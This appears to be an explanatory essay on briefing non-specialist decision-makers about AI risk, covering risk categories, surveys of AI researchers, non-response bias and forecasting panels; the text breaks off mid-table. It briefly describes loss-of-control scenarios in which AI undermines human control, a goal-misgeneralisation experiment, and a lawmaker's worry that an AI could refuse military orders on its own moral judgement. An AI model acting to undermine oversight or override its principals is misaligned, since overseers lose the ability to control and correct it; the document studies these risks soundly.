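# Briefing senior decision-makers on AI risk as a non-specialist: expert opinion, doubts about AI capability, framing and credibility

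## What a briefing on AI risk involves

A briefing on AI risk is a short talk or paper explaining to a decision-maker what harm advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do and how likely that harm is. The decision-maker may be anyone who can commit money or staff, or set policy or law, such as a minister, a legislator, a company director or the head of a foundation. Most of these briefings concern general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can write text, produce software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, rather than doing one job. Developers train such a system on very large amounts of data, adjusting its internal connections to improve its outputs, rather than programming its behaviour line by line. They cannot fully predict what it will do after training.

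In July, the United Nations (2026) released the preliminary report of its scientific panel on AI, saying that governments were making consequential decisions under great uncertainty and warning that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities. The people who explain these risks to officials are often not engineers. García Martínez, an economist by training, works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, describes 140 introductory briefings to UK parliamentarians and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026.

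Smaller occasions are probably more common. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on global risks, a user named Sanjay asked for help with a presentation to actuaries. The explanation had to be brief, as convincing as possible, and honest in its reasoning, aims that can conflict. One reply compared advanced AI with humans, whose rise has driven other species extinct. Another commenter thought analogies like this were useful for conveying the idea quickly, but too loose to count as arguments.

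### Ten minutes with a board

Suppose a charitable foundation is considering whether to fund work on AI risk. A staff member with no technical training has ten minutes to brief the board, or about 1,300 words at an ordinary speaking pace. One board member thinks AI only rearranges what people wrote, and so finds talk of danger faintly absurd. The others have no settled view, and they must also consider other applicants for the same money.

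The staff member cannot assume that everyone on the board will take "AI risk" to mean the same thing. The Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a roundtable of a US congressional subcommittee at which one member worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots. Another asked about pornographic images that use a real person's likeness, and a third feared that an AI system might stop the military from using lethal force because it judged the force immoral.

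### The kinds of risk

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a standard classification of AI risks, dividing them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. More than 100 experts helped to produce this review of the evidence, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Splitting the three categories a little further helps a lay audience.

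**Misuse** is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and fake sexual images, and attackers use it against computer systems. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a biological or chemical weapon.

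**Accidents** cause harm that nobody intended. AI systems invent facts, write faulty code and give misleading advice, and an agent can do damage before anyone checks its work. In a recent case, US Senator Hawley put 16 questions to OpenAI about a test that led to an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

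**Loss of control** is the kind of risk that board members are most likely to have seen in films. Bengio and colleagues use the term for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This would require AI systems that are able to undermine human control, that tend to use that ability, and that people have deployed with the access they need to do so. The tendency need not involve malice. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed in that place.

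Some experts think extreme AI risk scenarios are implausible, while others think they could end in human extinction. Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the abilities needed for such scenarios. They also reported that the length of task an AI agent can manage alone had been doubling about every seven months, which means it more than triples in a year, so anyone who repeats their judgement to a board should give its date.

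**Concentration of power** means a company, a government or a small group using AI to gain wealth, force or influence that nobody else can check. The international report has no chapter on it, though India's technology minister mentions it in a foreword. The chapter on jobs covers one economic route to it, a shift of earnings from workers to the owners of capital.

**Social and economic harm** is the broadest kind of risk. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could affect the tasks in around 60% of jobs in advanced economies, which does not mean that 60% of jobs will disappear. National studies from Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, but other research found fewer young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. There is also early evidence that relying on AI weakens critical thinking.

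### Extinction and smaller catastrophes

Most of these harms would leave a society able to recover. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. "Catastrophe" is a looser word for a very large harm. Each study sets its own threshold, so a probability of catastrophe means little unless the speaker says how large a harm counts as one.

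One reason to treat extinction separately from other disasters is the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that it would be much worse than a disaster that killed most people. He compared three outcomes, which later researchers adapted slightly: no disaster, a disaster that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. The step from the first to the second adds more deaths, but Parfit thought the step from the second to the third was much worse, because survivors can rebuild, while extinction ends everything that people might still have done.

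Most people do not see it that way unprompted. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put the comparison to members of the British public. Among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the step to extinction was the larger one. The share was 50% in a group that first read a short text about the long-term consequences, and 77% in a group told that survivors would go on to have a long and very happy future. The figures in an American sample were lower (19%, 39% and 67%). The larger share in the last group depends on an assurance that no briefer can honestly give. Still, the staff member can reasonably conclude that the word "extinction" does not convey why some people single it out, and that the reason needs a sentence of explanation. Whether to accept that reason is a moral question about future people, which the board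 is as well placed to answer as any computer scientist.

### Why a non-specialist has to rely on others

The likelihood of the harms is harder to assess. In *Experts*, a paper on how lay people can choose between rival authorities, Goldman (2001) calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot check whether it is true. Claims about whether today's training methods will still work on much stronger systems are esoteric to everyone in the boardroom, including the staff member. More reading helps only up to a point, because the specialists disagree.

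Goldman thinks a novice can still have grounds for trusting one expert over another, and lists five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts make to each other, agreement from further experts, credentials and other appraisals of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. All five can mislead. A fluent debater can seem better informed than a hesitant one who is right. Agreement adds little evidence if those who agree have copied one another, as in Goldman's example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A long list of signatures on a letter about AI is therefore weaker evidence if the signatories all took their view from the same few people.

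Applying the tests well takes some of the expertise that the novice lacks. For example, an outsider may not be able to tell whether experts reached the same view independently or copied one another. The tests therefore reduce the novice's dependence on trust but don't remove it.

Several teams have surveyed AI researchers about these risks, and the expert opinion a board hears will usually be a figure from one of these surveys. Any listener can ask three questions about that figure.

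1. **Whom did they ask?** Penn State's *Expert Judgments*, a course page on good practice, recommends choosing experts by explicit criteria and from different fields. People who build AI know how the systems work, but may know no more than the board does about wars or labour markets. Those who ignored the survey may also think differently from those who replied.

2. **What did they ask?** The same page recommends a clearly defined question that keeps technical judgements apart from value judgements. Wording can matter a great deal. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked American adults for the chance that humanity dies out within 100 years, from any cause, and about three quarters said 1% or more. In an earlier study that they cite, only 3.1% of participants gave a time frame of 100 years or less for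 human extinction. The two results are compatible. Someone can think extinction this century 5% likely and still give a date thousands of years away as a best guess.

3. **How well have such people predicted before?** Knowing a field and forecasting it are different skills. Pope, in *Devin G. Pope Says Expert Advice Isn’t Always Better*, describes asking 208 academics who study decision-making to predict which incentives would make people work hardest at a dull key-pressing task. They did fairly well, but by several measures no better than students and other non-experts. Key-pressing is a long way from AI, so this is a reason to ask about track records and no more than that. On extinction itself nobody has one. The most that a forecaster can offer is a record on nearer and smaller events.

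### What a probability means, and which average to quote

A researcher who puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 5% is giving a subjective probability, a number for how strongly one person expects something on the evidence they have. An insurer who says that 5% of houses in a district will flood has usually counted past floods, but there are no past extinctions from AI to count. It may help a board to picture a bag of twenty balls, one of them red. The researcher thinks extinction is about as likely as drawing the red ball blind. A single estimate like this can hardly be proved wrong, because unlikely things sometimes happen, but a large number of estimates can be checked, since about one in twenty of the events that a good forecaster rates at 5% should occur.

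These numbers can also change easily. In another study, Coleman and colleagues gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, the method of multiplying the chance of an outcome by its size, with a volcano as one of the examples. The trained group's median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, against 12% in the untrained group, though the training taught a way of reasoning, not how likely extinction is.

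Then there is the matter of averages. Suppose that seven researchers put the chance of some AI catastrophe at these values:

1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 80%

The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum divided by seven, which is 17%. If the last researcher had said 24% instead of 80%, the mean would drop to 9% and the median would not move. Both are correct summaries, so a speaker who wants to alarm or reassure can pick whichever suits. "Experts say 17%" describes the group poorly because five of the seven gave a lower figure, and "Experts say 5%" leaves out the researcher who said 80%. In ten minutes, the staff member has time to say that the middle answer was 5% and that the answers ran from 1% to 80%.

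Real surveys show the same gap. Coleman and colleagues surveyed 185 American adults in 2022. The median estimate of the chance of extinction within 100 years was 5%, and the mean was 20.1%.

### Belief, concern, priority and action

A briefing can change a board member in four ways. **Belief** is what they think is true or likely, for instance that AI can do more than rearrange old text. **Concern** is how much the risk troubles them. **Priority** is how they rank the problem against others that need the same money, and **action** is what they then do, such as voting for a grant. Studies that measure more than one of these give reason to doubt that a change in one leads to a change in the next.

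The priority people give to preventing extinction depends on how the question is asked. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 62.7% of their American participants agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When a second American sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Schubert and colleagues had earlier found that people leaned towards funding extinction prevention over areas such as education and health when they answered on a single scale.

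In a more telling experiment, Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be before it deserved top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about the death of a city of one million people, and their median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, against 20% for the other half. But the comparison barely changed how they weighed extinction against current problems. On a scale from −3 to +3, their average was 0.64, against 0.54 for the other half, a difference small enough to be chance. The participants were online volunteers thinking about extinction from any cause, so the result may not carry over to trustees with a budget.

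Climate change researchers have faced the gap between belief and action for longer. According to *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, about 72% of Americans believe the climate is changing, but many of them do nothing about it. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, a study of 51,224 people in 60 countries, therefore separately measured belief, support for nine policies, and willingness to do a tedious number-checking task linked to tree planting.

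García Martínez ran into the same problem in Parliament. Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted to ask what they could do: "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez now raises possible next steps earlier in the conversation. A foundation's board can act more easily than a single legislator, because it can approve a grant at the same meeting if the staff member has brought a proposal.

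## What surveys of AI researchers have found

In January 2024, newspapers reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, whose lead researcher, Katja Grace, surveyed the field in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods, which cites work from 2025, Grace describes the 2024 results as "coming soon", so it is worth checking for them before preparing a briefing. The 2023 answers show what researchers thought before the AI systems that board members use today were released.

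### Three rounds of nearly the same questions

In each round, the team wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences, where most research in the field appears. The questions hardly changed from one round to the next.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of names | Two conferences | The same two conferences | Five conferences and a journal |
| Researchers contacted | 1,634 | About 4,271 | 18,459 |
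| Replies | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| The same, mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Year with an even chance that AI can beat people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

In the first round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues offered a financial reward for taking a survey of about 12 minutes. In the third, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues tested whether payment raised the response rate by offering $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, and the researchers then offered everyone $50 or a donation to charity. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, because mentioning it might have attracted the people who worry about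 it. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues later published the results under the same title in a peer-reviewed journal.

Everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two questions about disaster. For the first, they had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist one day, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They then divided a probability of 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The medians and means in the table above come from this question.

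The second question was about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and did not require respondents to assume that such machines will exist. The team assigned its three versions at random.

| Cause named in the question | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
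| "future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Depending on the version of the question, 41% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. On the "extremely bad" question, 38% did.

The second row has a logical problem. Extinction through a failure to control AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, yet its median was twice as high. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) had reported the same pattern and offered two possible explanations. The gap might be chance, since different people answered each version, or people might be making the common mistake of finding a specific story more likely than the broad category that contains it. The 2022 groups had only about 150 people each. The gap appeared again in 2023 with several times as many, which makes chance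 the weaker explanation. A speaker who quotes the 10% should therefore include the question's wording, and should not choose that figure just because it is larger.

The median also hides considerable disagreement. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, while 48% put it at 10% or more. In 2023, one in ten put it at 25% or more. Respondents who gave worrying numbers were not necessarily pessimistic overall. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

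"Extinction" is a loose summary of the answers, because the questions combined extinction with permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts admits that nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between the two, though some respondents' written comments suggest that literal extinction was the smaller part. An accurate summary would be "a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power."

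In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 296 researchers from the same two conferences a similar question, and published the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was lower, at 2%, according to AI Impacts. The wording differed, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence, so the lower figure may come from the question rather than the people surveyed.

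### How far the wording moves the answers

The clearest evidence that wording affects the answers comes from questions about dates. In every round, the team asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The two questions should give nearly the same date, since an occupation is made up of tasks. In 2023, the group's forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

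Grace and colleagues do not know why the two versions of the question got such different answers. Respondents given the occupations version were first asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one at a time, and thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem harder. They may also have pictured employers adopting the machines, although the question asked only whether the machines could be built. The gap had already appeared in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), where researchers' median estimate of the chance of success within twenty years was 10% on the tasks version and 0.01% on the occupations version.

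A smaller change in the wording of the question also affected the answers. The team asked half of the 2023 respondents when machines would have an even chance of doing every task, and their answers came to 17 years. It gave the other half a set of years and asked how likely this was by each one, and their answers implied 34 years.

For these reasons, a minister should not be given a single date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the answers to the tasks and occupations questions and got an even chance of full automation by 2073. He also found that people had reported the earlier date, from the tasks question, far more widely than the later one. He recommends giving two points instead of one, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. These two points still don't show how much the respondents disagreed. The middle half of them put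 the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

The change between surveys is more reliable than the dates themselves. In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the tasks date moved 13 years earlier and the occupations date moved 48 years earlier. The wording stayed the same, so wording cannot explain the shift. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences, but respondents from the original two conferences held very similar views to the rest. It's fair to tell a board that researchers' expectations moved sharply earlier during 2023, but much less safe to say when researchers expect human-level AI.

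There is little evidence on whether these researchers forecast well. A forum post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, compared the first round's predictions with later events. It concluded that the experts had been somewhat accurate about which areas would advance fastest, but that AI had moved faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

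The wording of the question may also have inflated the 5%. In a separate study, Karger and colleagues showed college graduates the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than when they answered in the ordinary way. Perhaps people who write "5%" mean only that the risk is small.

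Grace gives four reasons to doubt that respondents who wrote figures such as 5% meant something far smaller. First, someone who believed the chance was one in a million, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1. Second, many respondents gave 10%, 20% or more, which are hard to read as clumsy attempts at a tiny number. Third, as far as she knows, researchers have only once seen people lower their estimates after being given examples of rare risks such as lightning, and it is an open question whether the lower estimates are more reliable. Fourth, if this effect were common and lasting, people who had thought a lot about advanced AI would probably have come across other rare risks and lowered their estimates, but theirs are similar to other respondents' or somewhat higher. These reasons don't show that every 5% is a considered estimate. A person with no settled view could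 easily write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", and that answer would reflect a mood as much as a belief. Giving AI researchers the lightning example would show how many of them are in that position.

### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers about their worries because it thought asking for probabilities was the wrong approach. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had posted papers in AI and related fields to an online repository. They ran the survey in June and July 2024, did not pay respondents, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys from people in more than 90 countries.

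The survey included one open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read the 3,718 answers and sorted them into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%, a little below bias, privacy and inequality.

That 3% depends partly on how the team divided answers into categories. It had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%), and some of those answers are about losing control of AI. One respondent in the "safety" category wrote that AGI was approaching and "we are not ready". Adding these four categories to the 3% gives 12%, which is too high, because some answers sit in two categories and others have little to do with catastrophe. The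 share whose greatest worry was some form of uncontrollable AI therefore lies between 3% and 12%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, makes the same point in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, conceding that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". The team split other subjects too, though, and malicious use and misuse add up to about 20% when counted just as generously.

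The UCL team also asked about AI as a whole. About 87% of researchers thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a UK government survey of the public the year before, the figures were 57% and 28%. The 87% includes researchers who thought the benefits and risks were equal, so quoting it without the words "or balanced" would overstate researchers' optimism.

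O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence, but their data are more mixed. Asked whether AGI was inevitable, 51% of respondents agreed and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%). Researchers may expect AGI and still worry more about other risks, such as fraud.

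### Why "5%" and "3%" do not conflict

The two headline numbers measure different things. The 5% is researchers' median estimate of the probability of a disaster, while the 3% is the share of people who named that disaster as their biggest worry about AI.

How likely people think a risk is and whether it is their main worry are separate questions. For example, a hundred homeowners might each put the chance of a serious fire at 5%, while only three say fire is what worries them most about the house and the other ninety-seven name damp or the mortgage. These answers are consistent, and an insurer and a builder would find different figures useful.

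The two surveys agree more than their authors' comments on each other suggest. The survey by Grace and colleagues, which had the alarming headline, also found wider concern among researchers about nearer harms. It asked them how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came top, with 86% calling for "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed with 79%, then dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools and authoritarian rulers using it to control people, both with 73%.

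The staff member from the previous section, who has ten minutes to speak, could give both results in two sentences: "In 2023 the middle answer among AI researchers was a 5% chance that AI leads to human extinction or something similarly permanent. When another team asked AI researchers what worried them most, only about 3% named an outcome like that, and more named misuse, false information and jobs." Either sentence alone would mislead the board, because the first suggests that researchers are preoccupied with extinction and the second suggests that they have dismissed it.

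### The people who did not reply

In 2023, 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its survey did not take part. If their views differ from those of the researchers who did, the results are skewed. This is called non-response bias, and it can be large even in a very big survey.

In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post presenting the survey's results, a user named lilly argued that researchers who think AI risk is silly may never have opened the survey. The commenter added that the 15% response rate was far below the 60% or so that leading medical journals ask for as a minimum, and that two computer science professors lilly knew had a different impression of their colleagues' level of concern. lilly suggested paying fewer people more. Grace answered that her team had tried offering $100 and that "if anything it lowered the response rate".

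Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied by asking how big the bias would have to be. Roughly 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something as bad. If these researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest, the true share would be about 18%.

If concerned researchers are three times as likely as others to answer a survey with a 15% response rate, they can make up 40% of the replies but only about 18% of the people invited. At that response rate, 100 replies require about 667 invitations. The 40 replies from concerned researchers would come from about 121 people, of whom 33% replied, and the other 60 from about 545 people, of whom 11% replied.

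The general formula, where *s* is the share in the survey and *k* is how many times likelier the concerned are to reply, is:

true share = *s* ÷ (*s* + *k* × (1 − *s*))

With *s* = 0.4 and *k* = 3, this is 0.4 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.18, which Christiano rounded to 20%. Even under this assumption, nearly one AI researcher in five would put the chance of extinction or something like it at 10% or more.

Christiano thought a threefold gap in response rates between concerned and unconcerned researchers was implausibly large for a survey presented as being about progress in AI. In the largest measurable gaps between groups, such as university and industry researchers, one group's response rate was about one and a half times the other's. A gap of that size would put the true share of concerned researchers at 31% if they were more likely to reply than others, and at 50% if they were less likely.

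The 5% median is easier to shift. On the "extremely bad" question, 58% of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. If researchers with that view were only 1.4 times as likely to reply as the rest, their true share would be half, and any larger gap would put the median below 5%. The median would still be above zero, and many researchers would still give 5% or more, but the true median could be a few points lower than the reported one.

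Grace and colleagues looked up samples of respondents and non-respondents to see who was less likely to reply. Compared with the average invitee, industry researchers were 61% as likely to reply, women 66%, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69%. Industry and university respondents gave the same median for extinction, so the shortage of industry researchers probably matters little. People who had studied in Asia also replied less often. Those who did reply gave a higher median, 10%, so the shortage of this group would bias the result downwards.

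Facts like these don't show whether people skipped the survey because of their opinions. AI Impacts tested this better by looking only at respondents who had given the social effects of very advanced AI little or no thought, and at most remembered the subject coming up in a few conversations. Their median was also 5%, so the figure can't come from campaigners who rushed to fill in the survey.

The test works less well in the other direction, because it cannot detect people who dislike the whole subject and close the page. AI Impacts estimates that about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and thinks many of them probably left before the third page, where extinction first comes up. In 2024 it asked people who had declined to take part why they had done so. Twelve answered, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.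 This sample is too small to show anything except that some people have this motive.

The UCL survey has the same problem, probably to a greater degree. The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%, because they count responses differently. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 5,318 (5.3%) finished it. The team analysed only the 4,260 (4.3%) who finished and ticked a consent box, which is presumably where AI Impacts got its figure. In the AI Impacts survey, 15% of those with a working email address answered something and 14% reached the last page. The completion rate was therefore about 14% for the AI Impacts survey and 5% for the UCL survey.

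O'Donovan and colleagues accept that their respondents may not be typical. Their main result would still hold if researchers who put existential risk first had been only half as likely to reply as everyone else. The formula would then give a true share of just under 7%, still a small minority.

### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, was among the about 20,000 people on the 2023 list but declined to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he explained that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some told respondents to assume machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a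 question could support an alarming conclusion.

He is right about the "extremely bad" question, which assumes that such machines will exist. A researcher who sees a 50% chance that they will ever exist, and a 10% chance of disaster if they do, should answer 10%, even though that researcher's overall chance of disaster from them is 5%. But the extinction questions did not make this assumption, and their median answers were 5% or 10%. On his point about perspective, AI Impacts notes that half of the respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction, but the other half did not.

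Dietterich also doubted that most respondents "are performing a careful risk analysis", and Grace's defenders largely agree. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Christiano considered this a much bigger complication than non-response. He read the results as showing that typical researchers have not thought hard about the subject and that their first reaction is to find a range of bad outcomes plausible. Respondents who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, against 5% for those who had thought little. Thinking about the subject may increase concern, or people who were already concerned may simply be more likely to think about it.

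Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He said it asked about extinction without giving any mechanism, so respondents were guessing about a vague scenario. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she does most emails from strangers asking for work. She suspected that a survey like this over-represents junior people, and the low response from much-cited authors supports this. She also noted that the organisers had left out AI ethics conferences, whose authors might well have ranked the risks differently.

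Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work to reduce AI risk, paid for the 2023 survey. Goldman advises novices to look at an expert's interests, and a board can reasonably do so here. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money went on paying respondents in order to reduce bias, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on that and then reintroduce it. Her assurance is less persuasive than the fact that the questions, methods and anonymised answers are public, so a critic such as Adamczewski can redo the analysis and reach a different date. The UCL team also has a point of view, and a reader should apply the same test to its paper, which argues that policymakers should spend less time on speculative risks.

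O'Donovan and colleagues object to the AI Impacts surveys altogether. They argue that AI Impacts treats researchers as people with special access to the future, and that asking for a probability reveals little about how uncertain and divided researchers are. The second objection seems wrong about the data, since in 2022 a quarter of respondents answered zero and nearly half answered 10% or more. But it is a fair criticism of how people use the data, because a newspaper that prints only "5%" leaves out that range of answers.

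Grace concedes that the answers are rough estimates and that experts are inconsistent forecasters. She defends the survey on the grounds that governments are relying on guesses about AI whether they admit it or not, and that people used to say nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. The survey shows that some are. The exact number hardly matters for that conclusion, which would hold even with a threefold gap in response rates or a badly worded question.

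### Other surveys, and one of a selected group

O'Donovan and colleagues summarise three more surveys. In one, published by the AAAI in 2025, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about only one route to AGI, so the result does not prove that experts do not expect AGI, as sceptics claim. A researcher can think that larger versions of today's systems will fall short and still expect a new method to succeed, which may be why half of the UCL respondents could call AGI inevitable. The question also did not cover the harm that AI could do without being AGI. In the same survey, 77% prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

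Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of 8%, and grouped them by how they saw both the risks and the benefits of AI. The largest group, 41%, saw high risks and high benefits, about double the share among the public. Another 21% were simply positive, against 4% of the public, and only about 10% were sceptical, against 25%. These figures help explain how 87% of researchers can be content with the overall balance while so many give disaster a chance of 5% or more. They are also a good reason not to sort experts into optimists and pessimists in a briefing.

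The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared the views of the public with those of 1,013 people it classed as AI experts. The experts were more optimistic about the technology than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation.

People who work on the risk itself give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. Nine of the 59 said 70% or more. The word "disempowerment" again made the answers harder to interpret. One respondent put extinction itself below 10%, and others thought that humans could lose power without the future turning out badly.

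These people know the arguments better than most of the researchers in the larger surveys, which is a reason to listen to them. But the organisers chose whom to invite, and people who think the risk is negligible seldom make a career of working on it. The 59 also include only those who agreed to share their answers. Their 25% shows what a committed group believes. It is five times the median answer that AI researchers in general gave in 2023, so presenting it as the view of "AI experts" would be misleading.

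## What forecasting panels and structured expert studies have found

The organisers of a forecasting panel choose its members, question the same people repeatedly and ask them to write down their reasons. They also define each outcome precisely enough for someone to settle later whether it happened. The researchers who took the AI Impacts surveys, by contrast, answered in minutes, and the answers that made headlines concern events nobody can check for decades. A change between two ordinary surveys may only mean that different people replied. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), repeated questioning of a fixed panel may help to separate real changes of mind from noise.

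A Delphi study is a related method that ends after a few rounds. Participants answer alone, read the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the others. The rounds also clear up disagreements caused only by participants reading a definition differently.

### Who sits on LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it through 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, whom the institute picked because policymakers would be likely to consult them. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Only 20 panelists work for a leading AI company. Since policy specialists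 are the largest group, it would be inaccurate to describe the panel as "AI scientists" rather than "AI experts".

About 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters also answer the same questions. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions. Most of these 60 earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament on world politics, run by a US intelligence research agency.

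Members typically spend 44 minutes on a survey. When forecasting a quantity, they give a middle estimate, a low one that they think has a 25% chance of being too high, and a high one that they think has a 25% chance of being too low. For example, the median expert's middle estimate was that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, and the median low estimate was 9%. Because each member gives a range, Murphy and colleagues could separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty. Each accounted for almost exactly half of the spread in forecasts.

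In LEAP, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy people gave much the same forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between the groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. This gives little support to a board member who suspects that the alarming numbers come from one profession. A concern about shared funding would have more basis, because Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 AI Impacts survey and also helped to fund LEAP.

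The exact wording of a forecasting question can produce odd results. In the ninth survey, or "wave", the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute decided that the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

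### Catastrophe if progress is slow, and if it is rapid

The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and contains LEAP's main forecasts about disaster. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* counts an event as a global catastrophe if it kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That is over 800 million deaths. The institute asked for conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities that assume something else happens first. Here the assumption was about how fast AI improves up to 2030. These are the median expert's answers for a catastrophe related to AI:

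| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
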